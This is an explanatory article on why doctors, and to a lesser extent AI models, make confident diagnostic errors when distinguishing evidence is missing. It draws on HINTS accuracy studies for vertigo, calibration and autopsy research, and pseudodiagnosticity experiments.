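# Confident errors from missing distinguishing information in doctors and AI models

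## What is certainty without distinguishing evidence?

A confident error is a wrong answer given with high confidence. A doctor may say they are sure, or an artificial intelligence (AI) model may assign a high probability to its answer. Some of these errors are bad luck, because even strong evidence occasionally points to the wrong answer. Others occur when nothing the doctor or model considered distinguishes the chosen answer from a rival. Doctors and psychologists have studied this problem for decades and have tried to reduce it with reflection, teaching, checklists and second opinions. Developers of AI models that read scans or answer questions face it too, and often try to detect it by measuring how uncertain a model is.

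### A patient with sudden vertigo

A patient comes to an emergency department with constant spinning dizziness, vomiting and an unsteady walk. Doctors call the list of diseases that could explain these findings a differential diagnosis. The two most important here are an inflammation of the inner ear's balance nerve, which is miserable but harmless, and a stroke at the back of the brain, which is dangerous to miss. *Diagnostic challenges in posterior circulation ischemic stroke presenting with acute dizziness* (Seetge and Tarnutzer, 2026) cites a death rate of 40% among patients whose stroke in the cerebellum went unrecognised.

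Suppose that 10% of patients like this one have a stroke. (The numbers in this example are rounded and only illustrative.) Bayes' rule gives the effect of each new finding on that 10%. The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so that 10% becomes odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the finding = odds before the finding × likelihood ratio

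The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding under one hypothesis, here stroke, divided by its probability under the rival hypothesis. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, the ratio for a positive test result ranges from 1, which has no diagnostic value, to infinity, which confirms the disease. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds of stroke.

If 80 of every 100 stroke patients vomit, and so do 80 of every 100 patients with the inflammation, the ratio for vomiting is 1 and the odds of stroke stay at 1 to 9. Unsteadiness that is equally common in both groups doesn't change the odds either. A doctor could add ten more such findings and the chance of stroke would still be 10%. By then the story would fit an inner-ear inflammation in every detail, but it would fit a stroke equally well. Psychologists use the word pseudodiagnosticity for trusting such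 evidence without asking how likely it is under the rival explanation.

A bedside examination of the eyes does better. Suppose it detects 95% of strokes (its sensitivity) and correctly rules out stroke in 90% of harmless cases (its specificity). A positive result then occurs in 95% of stroke patients and 10% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 9.5. This raises the odds of stroke from 1:9 to 9.5:9, or from a 10% chance to about 51%. A negative result occurs in 5% of stroke patients and 90% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 1/18, which lowers the chance of stroke from 10% to about 0.6%.

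Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such patients, 100 have a stroke. The examiner flags 95 of them, along with 90 of the 900 harmless cases, so 95 of the 185 flagged patients have a stroke. Of the 815 patients the examiner clears, 5 have a stroke.

A likelihood ratio near 1 seems realistic for the ordinary symptoms, because nausea or vomiting and an unsteady gait are part of the definition of acute vestibular syndrome (vertigo that starts suddenly and lasts more than a day), whatever its cause. Seetge and Tarnutzer cite a group of such patients in which everyone had trouble walking, and half of the stroke patients and half of the inner-ear patients could not stand unaided. But in a pooled analysis of 18 studies, extreme unsteadiness did help distinguish the causes: falling while upright had a likelihood ratio of 49 for a cause in the brain. The two results are hard to reconcile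 completely, since "cannot stand unaided" and "falls while upright" describe nearly the same patient. Much probably depends on how carefully the examiner grades the unsteadiness.

Vomiting may even make doctors more likely to miss a stroke. Among 115 patients with a stroke in the cerebellum, doctors at first missed 34%, and the odds of a miss were 2.3 times as high in patients with nausea and vomiting. This is weak evidence, because the confidence interval for that figure starts at 1.01.

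The starting figure of 10% lies between two real figures. Strokes account for 3% to 6% of all emergency visits for dizziness and about 25% of cases of acute vestibular syndrome. If the starting figure were 25%, the same eye examination would move the chance of stroke to 76% or 1.8%, depending on the result.

### How accurate is the eye examination?

The HINTS examination (head impulse, nystagmus, test of skew) helps distinguish inner-ear disease from stroke. The examiner turns the patient's head quickly and watches whether the eyes stay on their target, notes the direction of any nystagmus (involuntary eye movements), and checks whether the two eyes are out of line with each other. Inner-ear disease usually disrupts the reflex that holds the gaze steady, whereas many strokes spare it, so in a patient with continuing vertigo and nystagmus, a normal head impulse result is more worrying than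 an abnormal one.

Several groups have pooled the accuracy studies. Cochrane's *Head impulse, nystagmus, and test of skew (HINTS) examination* (2023) reports a sensitivity of 94.0% and a specificity of 86.9% for the basic version, based on 1,890 people. *Diagnostic accuracy of the physical examination in emergency department patients* (2023) gives slightly lower figures for HINTS, and far lower sensitivity for the general neurological examination that doctors would otherwise perform. *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* (Tarnutzer, Koohi and colleagues, 2025) gives higher figures for HINTS. JournalFeed's *Does HINTS Miss Stroke?*, a summary of a 2020 systematic review, reports a much worse result from the only included study in which emergency physicians as well as neurologists took part.

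The table applies each pair of figures to the example patient, whose chance of stroke starts at 10%. The studies counted all causes in the brain, most of which were strokes.

| Examination and source | Sensitivity | Specificity | Chance after an alarming result | Chance after a reassuring result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded example | 95% | 90% | 51% | 0.6% |
| HINTS, Tarnutzer and colleagues | 95.3% | 92.6% | 59% | 0.6% |
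| HINTS, Cochrane | 94.0% | 86.9% | 44% | 0.8% |
| HINTS, *Diagnostic accuracy of the physical examination in emergency department patients* | 92.9% | 83.4% | 38% | 0.9% |
| General neurological examination, same source | 46.8% | 92.8% | 42% | 6.0% |
| HINTS, single study in JournalFeed | 83.3% | 43.8% | 14% | 4.1% |

In the bottom row, an alarming result has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5. The examination has the same name and three steps as in the rows above, but it has lost most of its power to distinguish.

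Researchers dispute why that happened. The 2020 reviewers found a sensitivity of 96.7% and a specificity of 94.8% when only neurologists or neuro-ophthalmologists examined patients, which suggests that emergency physicians cannot perform the exam well enough. Nakatsuka and Molloy (2022), in *The HINTS examination and STANDING algorithm in acute vestibular syndrome*, object that the study with poor results gave emergency physicians no training, that its examiners had specialist training in stroke neurology, and that 15% of its patients withdrew. Tarnutzer and colleagues instead blame the choice of patients, because the study included dizzy people without nystagmus. Many of them had healthy balance organs and therefore a normal head impulse test, which the HINTS rules count as a sign of stroke. This explanation is more convincing because it accounts for the sharp drop in specificity in particular.

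Training seems to matter, and not much seems to be needed. Nakatsuka and Molloy pooled two Italian studies in which 11 trained emergency physicians examined 450 patients with STANDING, a related routine that adds a balance check, and reached a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 88%. They found no usable data on trained emergency physicians using HINTS itself. In 2025, Tarnutzer and colleagues cited studies in which two to six hours of instruction gave emergency physicians high accuracy with HINTS. They also cited a comparison in which non-specialists matched experts on sensitivity but had a specificity of 89%, compared with 98% for experts.

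Cochrane's reviewers still rated the evidence for HINTS as low in certainty, and neurologists had performed half of the studies in the review. *GRACE-3*, a guideline from the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine, recommends the examination only for patients with nystagmus and only when trained clinicians perform it. The rounded figures of 95% and 90% are fair within those limits.

### Calibration

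A person or model is calibrated when confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. This applies to both a doctor who says "80% sure" and a model that outputs a probability of 0.8. Checking calibration requires many answers, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

Calibration does not require any distinguishing evidence. If 10% of vertigo patients have strokes, a doctor or a model that gives every one of them a 90% chance of a harmless cause is perfectly calibrated and cannot tell one patient from another. Real figures show how easily the two come apart. According to *Leadership Perceptions, Educational Struggles and Barriers, and Effective Modalities for Teaching Vertigo*, emergency physicians misdiagnose 35% of strokes that present with dizziness, and yet only 1 in 500 patients whom they send home with a diagnosis of dizziness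 or vertigo has a diagnosed stroke within a month. A physician who felt 99% sure about each discharge would, on the second number, be slightly too modest. (Strokes that nobody ever diagnosed are missing from it.)

So even a calibrated reasoner makes some confident errors, like missing the 5 strokes among the 815 patients whom the examiner cleared. The problem is being more confident than the evidence justifies. Suppose that a doctor has seen only the vomiting and the unsteadiness but says "99% harmless" to all 1,000 patients. At that level of confidence, the doctor should make about 10 errors but instead makes 100.

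### Missing information is not enough

Lacking distinguishing evidence did not by itself make the doctor in that example overconfident. A colleague who had the same findings but knew that nobody had yet examined the patient's eyes could justifiably say "10% stroke". Without even a base rate, a reasoner with n possible answers can assign each a probability of 1/n, which *Known Unknowns* (Walters, Fernbach and colleagues, 2015) calls the ignorance prior. A reasoner becomes overconfident by also failing to notice the gap in the evidence or by filling it with findings whose ratio is near 1.

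Walters and colleagues tested whether noticing missing information makes people less overconfident. They gave university students eight general-knowledge questions with four options each and measured overconfidence as average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers. Overconfidence was 23.5 points among students who simply answered and 15.5 among those prompted to first write down two pieces of missing information that would have helped. About half of that difference came from a rise in correct answers that could easily have been chance. In a later experiment, 121 adults answered ten two-option questions without the prompt and ten with it. Their overconfidence fell from 5.5 points to 0.8 while accuracy stayed at 62%, so the drop came from lower confidence.

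On topics where participants were normally overconfident, the prompt reduced their overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. It had no significant effect on the other topics, so it did not simply make people less confident across the board, though the difference between the two sets of topics narrowly missed statistical significance. The questions were about things like food calories and presidents, where less is at stake than in a diagnosis.

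People seldom notice missing information unprompted. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) asked 1,261 Americans whether a school with a failing water supply should merge with another. A control group read three arguments for merging, three against and one neutral fact. Everyone else read the neutral fact and only one side's arguments. They rated the adequacy of their information as highly as the control group did, and were more confident in their recommendation (71 versus 65 on a 100-point scale).

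The confidence result came from an exploratory measure, and someone who takes a one-sided article at face value has reason to feel more confident. The equal ratings of adequacy are more informative. When some of the one-sided readers later received the missing arguments, their confidence fell and their recommendations came into line with the control group's, so those arguments would have mattered to them.

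Walters and colleagues distinguish two kinds of unknowns that people overlook. A retrievable unknown is one the person would recognise if asked. An unretrievable unknown is one whose relevance the person would first have to learn, so no amount of prompting brings it to mind.

### Five points of loss

Between the patient and the final answer, distinguishing information can get lost at five points.

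A doctor may lack distinguishing evidence because nobody collected it. In *Usage of the HINTS exam and neuroimaging*, 7% of emergency patients with a final diagnosis of inner-ear vertigo had received the HINTS eye examination, and 36% had received a brain scan. A scan can seem thorough but still miss a stroke. Tarnutzer and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that computed tomography (CT) detects 28.5% of strokes in patients with acute vestibular syndrome. Even if CT never raised a false alarm, a clean scan would lower the illustrative patient's chance of stroke only from 10% to about 7%. If the doctor knows HINTS but forgot to perform it, the missing examination is a retrievable unknown.

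Doctors also lose distinguishing information when they never consider the rival diagnosis, because they then have only one hypothesis to compare with the evidence. Tarnutzer and colleagues report that doctors are seven times as likely to misdiagnose a stroke in patients aged 18 to 44 as in those aged 75 or older. Doctors readily diagnose migraine in a young woman with vertigo and a headache, although a tear in a neck artery can cause both symptoms. Medical researchers call it premature closure when a doctor settles on a diagnosis before considering or testing the reasonable alternatives.

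Sometimes a doctor sees the finding but does not know what it means. Simone Vanni, an emergency physician at Careggi University Hospital, and his co-authors cite studies in which emergency physicians recorded whether most dizzy patients had nystagmus but did not use this to decide on further tests. Doctors can make the same mistake with the head impulse test, since one who has not learned its rule will find a normal response reassuring. This missing knowledge is an unretrievable unknown, and the remedy is teaching.

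A trained model can lose information when it converts an input into its learned representation, the internal values it uses to produce an answer. Suppose a model receives videos of patients' eyes, and its internal values track how fast the eyes move but not whether one sits slightly higher than the other. Two patients who differ only in that misalignment will have the same internal values, so no later step can distinguish them, including any step that computes confidence from those values.

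Finally, a doctor may notice the finding but let something else outweigh it. Suppose the illustrative patient falls while upright, a finding with the likelihood ratio of 49 given earlier. The chance of stroke rises from 10% to about 84%. An early magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scan then shows no stroke. Such scans miss about 20% of strokes in dizzy patients, so the negative result has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.2, and the chance of stroke is still slightly above 50%. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that, within each diagnosis, the scan result does not depend on how unsteady the patient is.) A doctor who rules out stroke because of the scan has wrongly disregarded the fall.

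Tarnutzer and colleagues describe a 93-year-old man who could not stand without falling to the right and whose MRI showed no stroke 36 hours after his symptoms began. His doctors took the falling seriously and repeated the scan at 72 hours. The second scan showed a stroke in the brainstem.

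## Does a doctor's confidence show when a diagnosis is wrong?

On average, doctors are somewhat more confident when their diagnosis is right than when it is wrong, but the gap is small. Researchers have measured this by giving doctors cases with known answers and asking for a diagnosis and a confidence rating. When cases get harder, confidence falls much less than accuracy does. Doubt gives doctors a reason to repeat a scan or ask a colleague, so losing distinguishing information would do less harm if they felt unsure whenever it happened.

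### Easier and harder cases

Meyer and Singh, in *Calibrating how doctors think and seek information to minimise errors in diagnosis*, argue that overconfident doctors stop gathering information too early. They draw on an experiment they ran with colleagues, in which 118 general internists in the United States diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. Each case came in four stages: the patient's history, the physical examination, general test results and a definitive test. After every stage, the internists named one to three possible diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Before seeing the definitive result, they also listed any further help they wanted, such as more tests, a referral or reference material.

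The internists correctly diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases and 5.8% of the harder ones. Their average confidence was 7.2 on the easier cases and 6.4 on the harder ones. If a rating of 6.4 means "64% sure", they were overconfident by 17 points on the easier cases and by 58 points on the harder ones. (A scale from 0 to 10 is not quite a probability, so these figures are rough.)

The 58-point gap between confidence and accuracy is probably a poor guide to ordinary practice. Almost everyone failed the two harder cases, so a calibrated internist would have had to rate a diagnosis they had just named at about 0.6. It is more worrying that the ratings hardly changed between cases about half the internists solved and cases almost nobody solved.

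The more confident internists also asked for fewer additional tests. The internists requested more reference material for harder cases, so difficulty had some effect. But Meyer and Singh report that the internists tended to stay overconfident and keep their diagnoses as new results came in.

Meyer and Singh suspect that overconfidence causes similar harm earlier, while the doctor is still asking questions. They cite an experiment with simulated patients in which general practitioners, under no time limit, often failed to ask about further symptoms of lung cancer. Those who uncovered these symptoms were more likely to investigate. Overconfidence is only a proposed explanation for the failure to ask.

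### How often are confident doctors wrong?

*Do physicians know when their diagnoses are correct?* (Friedman, Gatti and colleagues, 2005) used a wider range of cases. The researchers wrote detailed summaries of 36 difficult cases and gave nine to each of 72 senior medical students, 72 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 72 experienced internists on medical school faculties. They counted an answer as correct if the participant's list of diagnoses included the true one. They measured confidence indirectly, by asking how likely participants were to seek help with the case.

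*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) adds, from an interview with Friedman, that the summaries often left out biopsies or scans that would have led directly to the answer. The experiment therefore partly tested whether doctors notice that distinguishing evidence is missing.

In the table, the students' accuracy and the last two columns are approximate calculations from the published percentages.

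| Group | Correct | Confidence matched correctness | Wrong when confident | Wrong when not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 26% | 78% | 37% | 81% |
| Residents | 44% | 63% | 41% | 65% |
| Faculty | 50% | 64% | 32% | 62% |

Faculty physicians were wrong about twice as often when they lacked confidence as when they had it. But they were still wrong in about a third of the cases where they felt no great need for help. The students' confidence matched their correctness most often, which Friedman attributes to their knowing that the cases were too hard for them.

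Friedman concluded that if diagnostic software gives advice only when doctors ask for it, they will go without advice in many of the cases where they need it. But constant advice can lead a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis.

Both experiments used cases that doctors usually got wrong or struggled to get right. Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, used easier ones, giving 52 physicians in France 60 vignettes of patients with acute headaches unrelated to an injury. Half the vignettes contained at least one warning sign, such as a stiff neck or an abrupt onset, that official guidelines treat as a reason for urgent investigation. The physicians chose between "urgent" and "non-urgent" and marked their confidence on a line from 50% (a random guess) to 100% (certainty).

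The physicians were right 78.6% of the time, and their confidence averaged 87.5%. Their mean confidence was 89.0% when they correctly recognised an urgent case and 84.2% when they missed one. A physician who wrongly decided that a dangerous headache could wait was therefore only about 5 points less confident, on average, than one who recognised the danger. On average, each physician missed 8.4 out of 30 urgent cases.

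The number of warning signs affected accuracy but had no significant effect on confidence. For the typical vignette with a single warning sign, 58% of physicians answered correctly, compared with about 87% for vignettes with none or at least two. Like the 118 internists, these physicians seemed barely aware of which cases were hard.

### Probabilities before and after a test

In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis before and after Testing* (2021), Morgan, Pineles and colleagues came closer to explaining how doctors become too sure, which a confidence rating does not reveal. They asked 553 practitioners at outpatient clinics in eight US states, most of them residents or fully trained physicians, to estimate the probability of a disease in four common situations. The practitioners gave estimates before the test, after a positive result and after a negative result.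 An expert panel worked out the correct ranges from published research.

The table gives the median estimates after a positive result and the likelihood ratios that the practitioners' answers implied. Cardiac ischaemia is a poor blood supply to the heart muscle.

| Disease and test | Practitioners' estimate | Evidence | Implied likelihood ratio | Ratio in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, chest X-ray | 95% | 46–65% | 4.8 | 2.6 |
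| Breast cancer, mammography | 50% | 3–9% | 44.3 | 13–33 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, exercise stress test | 70% | 2–11% | 21 | 2.0–2.7 |
| Urinary tract infection, urine culture | 80% | 0–8.3% | 9 | 9 |

The stress test shows what happens when doctors trust a weak finding too much. An estimate of 70% after a likelihood ratio of 21 implies a starting probability of about 10%. With a ratio of 2.7, the same starting point would have led to only 23%. (These calculations combine medians, so they are approximate.)

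In the urine example, the practitioners judged the test correctly, but their final estimate was still far too high. Working backwards from 80% with a ratio of 9 gives a starting probability of about 31%, compared with about 1% when working backwards from the top of the evidence range. A better understanding of the test would not have helped, because their estimate was already too high before the test.

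After a clear chest X-ray, the practitioners still gave pneumonia a 50% chance, although the evidence supports 10% to 19%. Morgan and colleagues found that the practitioners tended to overestimate the chance of disease, which leads to too much confidence when a doctor diagnoses a disease and too little when a doctor rules one out.

### Certain diagnoses at autopsy

Autopsies let researchers check diagnoses of real patients, not just answers to vignettes. In a few studies, researchers also recorded how certain the doctors had been. Podbregar, Voga and Krivec (2001), in *Should we confirm our clinical diagnostic certainty by autopsies?*, reviewed the records of patients who died in an intensive care unit over two years. They graded each diagnosis made before death as completely certain, slightly uncertain or very uncertain. Of the 270 patients who died, 126 had an autopsy.

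In 8.7% of patients whose doctors were certain of the diagnosis, autopsies revealed a missed condition whose treatment would probably have changed the outcome. The rate was 10.0% when doctors were slightly uncertain and 10.5% when they were very uncertain, so the worst errors were almost equally common at every level of certainty. But these percentages represent only about 5, 3 and 4 patients, so even a large real difference could have gone unnoticed.

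*Diagnostic accuracy in the medical intensive care unit* (2001), a conference abstract of the same study, reports that autopsies fully confirmed 60.3% of the "certain" diagnoses, and 40.0% and 34.2% at the other two levels of certainty. So about 40% of the "certain" diagnoses were wrong or incomplete, although most of the omissions would probably not have affected treatment. Podbregar and colleagues concluded that no level of certainty could predict the autopsy findings. That seems too strong, because the percentages correspond to 35 of 58, 12 of 30 and 13 of 38 patients, and a standard chi-squared test on those counts gives p = 0.03. Certainty was probably related to whether the diagnosis was complete.

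All these rates are hard to generalize because of how patients were selected for autopsy. Autopsied patients were younger on average, and they included 15 of the 16 patients with very uncertain diagnoses and no chronic disease. Puzzling deaths were overrepresented, which probably raised the overall error rate. The 40% figure for "certain" diagnoses may also be too high, if relatives or doctors requested some of those autopsies because something didn't seem right. Patients who survived, perhaps because their diagnosis was correct, are not included.

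Selection is often more severe than this. In *Discrepancies between clinical and postmortem diagnoses*, 49 of 636 patients who died in intensive care had an autopsy. Researchers could review 38 of these cases and found major missed diagnoses in 15 (39%). It is unknown whether this rate applies to the 587 patients who had no autopsy.

One comparison suggests that doctors are not very good at picking the cases that need checking. Autopsies failed to confirm 15% of the main diagnoses in cases where physicians said they would have requested an autopsy, and 14% in cases where they said they would not have.

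### Are doctors generally overconfident?

Outside experiments, doctors often say they are unsure. Emergency clinicians interviewed for *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department* described wavering over the diagnosis and treating some patients just in case they had pneumonia. This is far from the 95% in the survey by Morgan and colleagues. *My confidence in the diagnosis is low* (2026) adds that physicians can be very uncertain about the final diagnosis and still feel confident in their approach, so their answers to a question about "confidence" could be about either feeling.

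In the experiment by Friedman and colleagues, faculty physicians were right but unsure in about 23% of all cases and wrong but confident in about 13%, so underconfidence was more common than overconfidence. The confident errors still matter more for patient safety, because a doctor who sees no need for help has little reason to look for the mistake.

In *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, Aiyer, Higham and Yeung reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which analysed calibration. Of these, some found overconfidence and others underconfidence, and confidence often did not match accuracy. The findings differ partly because researchers measure calibration in different ways. Some subtract average accuracy from average confidence. Others compare each doctor's confidence when right and when wrong, or check whether confidence and accuracy correlate.

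The French headache experiment shows how much the choice matters, because its data support a different verdict on each measure:

- Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 8.9 points, so the physicians were overconfident.
- The typical physician was 4 points more confident when right than when wrong, so they had some insight into their errors.
- Physicians with higher average confidence were no more accurate than the others.
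- When asked at the end how many cases they had solved, the physicians underestimated their score by an average of 9.6 points. (Lakhlifi and colleagues also report a median estimate of 83%, which is hard to reconcile with this.)

The 4-point gap is the most relevant figure for catching confident errors, because a doctor must decide for each patient whether to look further. Lakhlifi and colleagues caution that their physicians were accurate and confident on most cases, which left little room on the scale for a larger gap.

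Aiyer and colleagues found that experienced clinicians seem better at recognising complex cases and lowering their confidence, but calibration did not improve with experience in every study. One study found no direct link between residents' medical knowledge and their calibration. Most of the research used written vignettes, which may give misleading results. In one comparison, nurses were less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than with written vignettes.

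### Why doctors seldom learn that they were wrong

Doctors could learn when to distrust their confidence if they regularly found out what happened to their patients. In Op-Med's *What is Constructive Feedback in Medicine?*, Meyer and Singh explain that a patient with a wrong diagnosis may go to an emergency department or another physician, and the first doctor never hears about it. For example, few of the vertigo patients described earlier who are sent home turn out to have had a stroke. A doctor may work for a long time before one of those few comes back, and some will go to a different hospital.

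Most clinicians assume their diagnosis was right unless someone tells them otherwise, according to Mark Graber and Eta Berner, two researchers on diagnostic error cited in the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine's *Feedback, on the Learning Curve to Improved Diagnosis*.

Even colleagues in the same hospital often don't tell a doctor how a case turned out. *Exploring current physicians' failure to communicate clinical feedback back to transferring physicians* reports that hospital doctors who took over a patient gave the previous doctor any follow-up in only 17% of cases. Opposite work schedules, competing duties and hierarchy made follow-up harder. Doctors were more likely to report back when the previous doctor had seemed uncertain or had asked for news. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis shows no uncertainty and has less reason to ask, so may be less likely to hear about the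 error. But doctors saw little value in reporting cases that had turned out as expected, so they should be more likely to report a surprising error.

Clinicians want to know their patients' later diagnoses and outcomes. In *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, a survey of German ambulance services, 95.4% of respondents said they would use an official way to learn the hospital's diagnosis. Some emergency clinicians in *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* kept handwritten lists of patients to look up later. They said outcomes were usually unavailable and the news they did receive was mostly bad. Clinicians who hear only about failures also get a distorted picture of their accuracy, because calibration depends on knowing about successes as well.

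Autopsies used to provide some of this feedback. According to *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy*, the autopsy rate in Germany fell from almost 60% in the 1960s to about 10% in 2000–2003.

### Does feedback improve a doctor's confidence?

Meyer and Singh want health systems to give doctors regular feedback on their diagnoses, for learning and without punishment. They propose combining statistics on things a doctor can change, such as test results that nobody acted on, with detailed reviews of individual cases and input from colleagues on the wider team. The feedback should cover how the doctor gathered information as well as whether the diagnosis was right, because a doctor who is told only that a diagnosis was wrong has little to act on. Meyer and Singh acknowledge that hearing about errors could make doctors order too many tests, and that lessons from one case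 may not apply to the next.

Experiments have so far tested simpler versions. *Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (Kuhn, van den Berg and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study in which seeing the correct diagnoses for three cases improved participants' calibration on three new ones. Those cases were easy, so participants could have improved just by raising their confidence on every case. Kuhn and colleagues repeated the idea with harder cases. They gave 69 general practice residents 12 vignettes and showed half of the residents the correct diagnosis after each one.

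Feedback did not significantly improve the residents' calibration. A later breakdown of the results showed that it lowered confidence mainly in correct diagnoses. On a scale from 1 to 9, average confidence in correct diagnoses was 6.5 without feedback and 5.9 with it, while average confidence in wrong diagnoses was 5.3 without feedback and 5.1 with it. The gap was 1.2 points without feedback and 0.8 with it. The residents seem to have learned that they made many mistakes, but not how to tell which diagnoses were wrong.

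*Impact of performance and information feedback on medical interns' confidence–accuracy calibration* (Staal, Katarya and colleagues, 2023) reports a better result with chest X-rays. Dutch medical interns diagnosed 20 X-rays and received either no feedback, only whether they were right or wrong, or the correct diagnosis with an explanation. They then diagnosed ten new X-rays without feedback. Accuracy on the new X-rays was 49% without earlier feedback, 65% after right-or-wrong feedback and 68% after explanations. Average confidence rose much less, from 5.7 out of 10 to 6.4 in both feedback groups.

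The interns without feedback were thus about 8 points overconfident, and those with feedback were not overconfident on average. The difference arose because the second group's diagnoses improved, and Staal and colleagues say they cannot tell whether these interns also became better at judging their own accuracy. Feedback did not improve calibration on the difficult X-rays, although the test included only two of them.

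Evidence from clinical practice is even more limited. Almanac, a publication on continuing medical education, describes a project that invited 260 emergency and urgent care clinicians to review their own cases at risk of diagnostic error, but only 71 did. Those who found an error were much more likely to say they had changed their approach to diagnosis, but these self-reports do not show that their later diagnoses or confidence improved.

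*Calibrate Dx* (2022), published by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a more structured method in which clinicians review a selection of their own cases and then discuss them with a trusted colleague. The research organisation RAND recruited clinics and hospitals for a field test through September 2025. In the plan for that test, *Supporting Statement Part A*, the measure of effectiveness is clinicians' self-efficacy, meaning their belief in their own ability to diagnose. Self-efficacy is a poor measure for this purpose because it could rise even if clinicians became more overconfident.

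Baylor College of Medicine's *Evaluation of Calibrate Dx* (2024) describes a second project, which is meant to develop a way to measure calibration itself in real hospital work and then test whether Calibrate Dx improves it. The project runs until January 2029.

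## Why do findings that fit several diseases make doctors surer?

Findings that fit several diseases can make doctors surer of one diagnosis when they don't consider how well those findings fit the rival diagnosis. This habit is called pseudodiagnosticity, and psychologists first studied it with puzzles unrelated to medicine.

### A pot from one of two islands

Michael Doherty and three colleagues at Bowling Green State University introduced the term "pseudodiagnosticity" in 1979. They gave participants two hypotheses and two pieces of evidence. Participants could look up any two of the four probabilities of a piece of evidence under a hypothesis. The researchers argued that the only useful choice was the same piece of evidence under both hypotheses, because only that pair gives a likelihood ratio. Most participants chose a different pair and still drew a conclusion.

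In *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981) repeated the experiment with 167 psychology students. Each student imagined finding a pot on the seabed. It had a wide mouth and a curved handle, and came from either Coral Island or Shell Island. Each island had registered about 1,000 pots. Stickers covered the percentages below, and each student could peel off two.

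| Feature | Coral Island | Shell Island |
|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

A student who peeled off both Coral stickers learned that most Coral pots have wide mouths and most have curved handles, so the pot seemed to come from Coral Island. But both features are slightly more common on Shell Island, so if they are independent, there is about a 55% chance that the pot came from there.

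After each answer, the students learned which island was more likely, then went on to the next pot, for three more pots. One group also had to peel off a third sticker each time, so they always saw information about the same feature for both islands. By the fourth pot, 71% of this group chose a useful pair, compared with 33% of those who only received the answers.

Students who reached the right answer by luck had little reason to change their approach. In the group without the third sticker, 41 students chose an uninformative pair for the third pot and were right anyway, and all 41 chose an uninformative pair again for the fourth. Doctors could easily fall into the same habit with dizzy patients, since a doctor who never asks whether the symptoms would also fit a stroke will usually be right.

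### Two diseases and a rash

In 1982, Kern and Doherty gave a medical version to 65 senior medical students. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) describes it in detail. A patient on an island has a high fever and a rash, caused by either disease A or disease B, which are equally common there. The students learned that 84% of patients with disease A have a rash. They could then uncover one more percentage: how many patients with disease B have a rash, or how many patients with either disease have a fever.

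The table shows what the rash would mean for different percentages in disease B, leaving the fever aside.

| Rash in disease A | Rash in disease B | Likelihood ratio for A | Chance of disease A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84% | 10% | 8.4 | 89% |
| 84% | 42% | 2 | 67% |
| 84% | 84% | 1 | 50% |
| 84% | 100% | 0.84 | 46% |

The first column never changes, yet the rash can be strong evidence for disease A, no evidence at all, or weak evidence against it.

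Each student did two such problems. Only 11 of the 65 asked about the same symptom in the other disease both times, and about seven would have done so by guessing randomly. Most students looked for more information about a single disease.

A doctor who learns how common a finding is in one disease can avoid this error by checking how common it is in the other disease being considered. This is called the competing-hypotheses rule. *Differential diagnosis and the competing-hypothesis heuristic* (Wolf, Gruppen and Billi, 1985) tested whether 89 new doctors would follow it. Only 24% did so in all three cases. Of those, 97% found the more likely diagnosis, compared with 53% of the others.

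That gap partly depends on which numbers the researchers hide. In one of the 1996 experiments by Doherty and colleagues, 155 psychology students worked on similar problems, and only 11 got the wrong answer. Students who had looked up the supposedly useless information did about as well as the rest, because the hidden numbers happened to support the same answer.

Among students with the right answer, confidence hardly depended on whether they had compared the two hypotheses. Those who had were 68.3% sure on average, and those who had instead looked up a second fact about the same hypothesis were 68.5% sure.

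People do understand the comparison when they see both numbers. In a 1986 experiment by Skov and Sherman, participants had to identify an invisible creature as a "Glom" or a "Fizo". They were shown how common each feature was in both species, and they strongly preferred to ask about the features that best separated the two. People seem to have trouble thinking of the second number when it isn't shown.

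Medical references often omit how common a symptom is among people with a disorder and among people without it. Doherty and colleagues point out that the 1994 edition of the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual gives neither frequency. Clinical experience may not supply this information either. They quote the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that clinicians who have worked only with child abusers cannot learn from that experience what distinguishes abusers from other people.

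### Adding typical findings to a case

Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, directly tested whether findings that fit several diseases make doctors surer. They gave 55 residents at the University of Calgary short referral letters and asked how likely a particular disease was. One letter described a 55-year-old woman whose high blood pressure was hard to control, and asked how likely she was to have Cushing's syndrome, a rare disorder in which the body has too much of the hormone cortisol.

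Some residents read only that. Others read a longer letter, which added that the woman was obese, had brown stretch marks that might have come from her four pregnancies, and had slightly raised blood sugar. Phang and colleagues chose these details because they are typical of Cushing's syndrome but don't help distinguish it from other explanations.

Across two cases of this kind, the longer letters multiplied the odds that residents gave the disease by 2.83 (95% confidence interval 1.30 to 6.15). A resident who would have said 10% after the short letter would say about 24% after the long one. Most of the residents had learned Bayes' rule at medical school. The experiment measured only probability estimates, so it is unclear how many residents would have made a wrong diagnosis.

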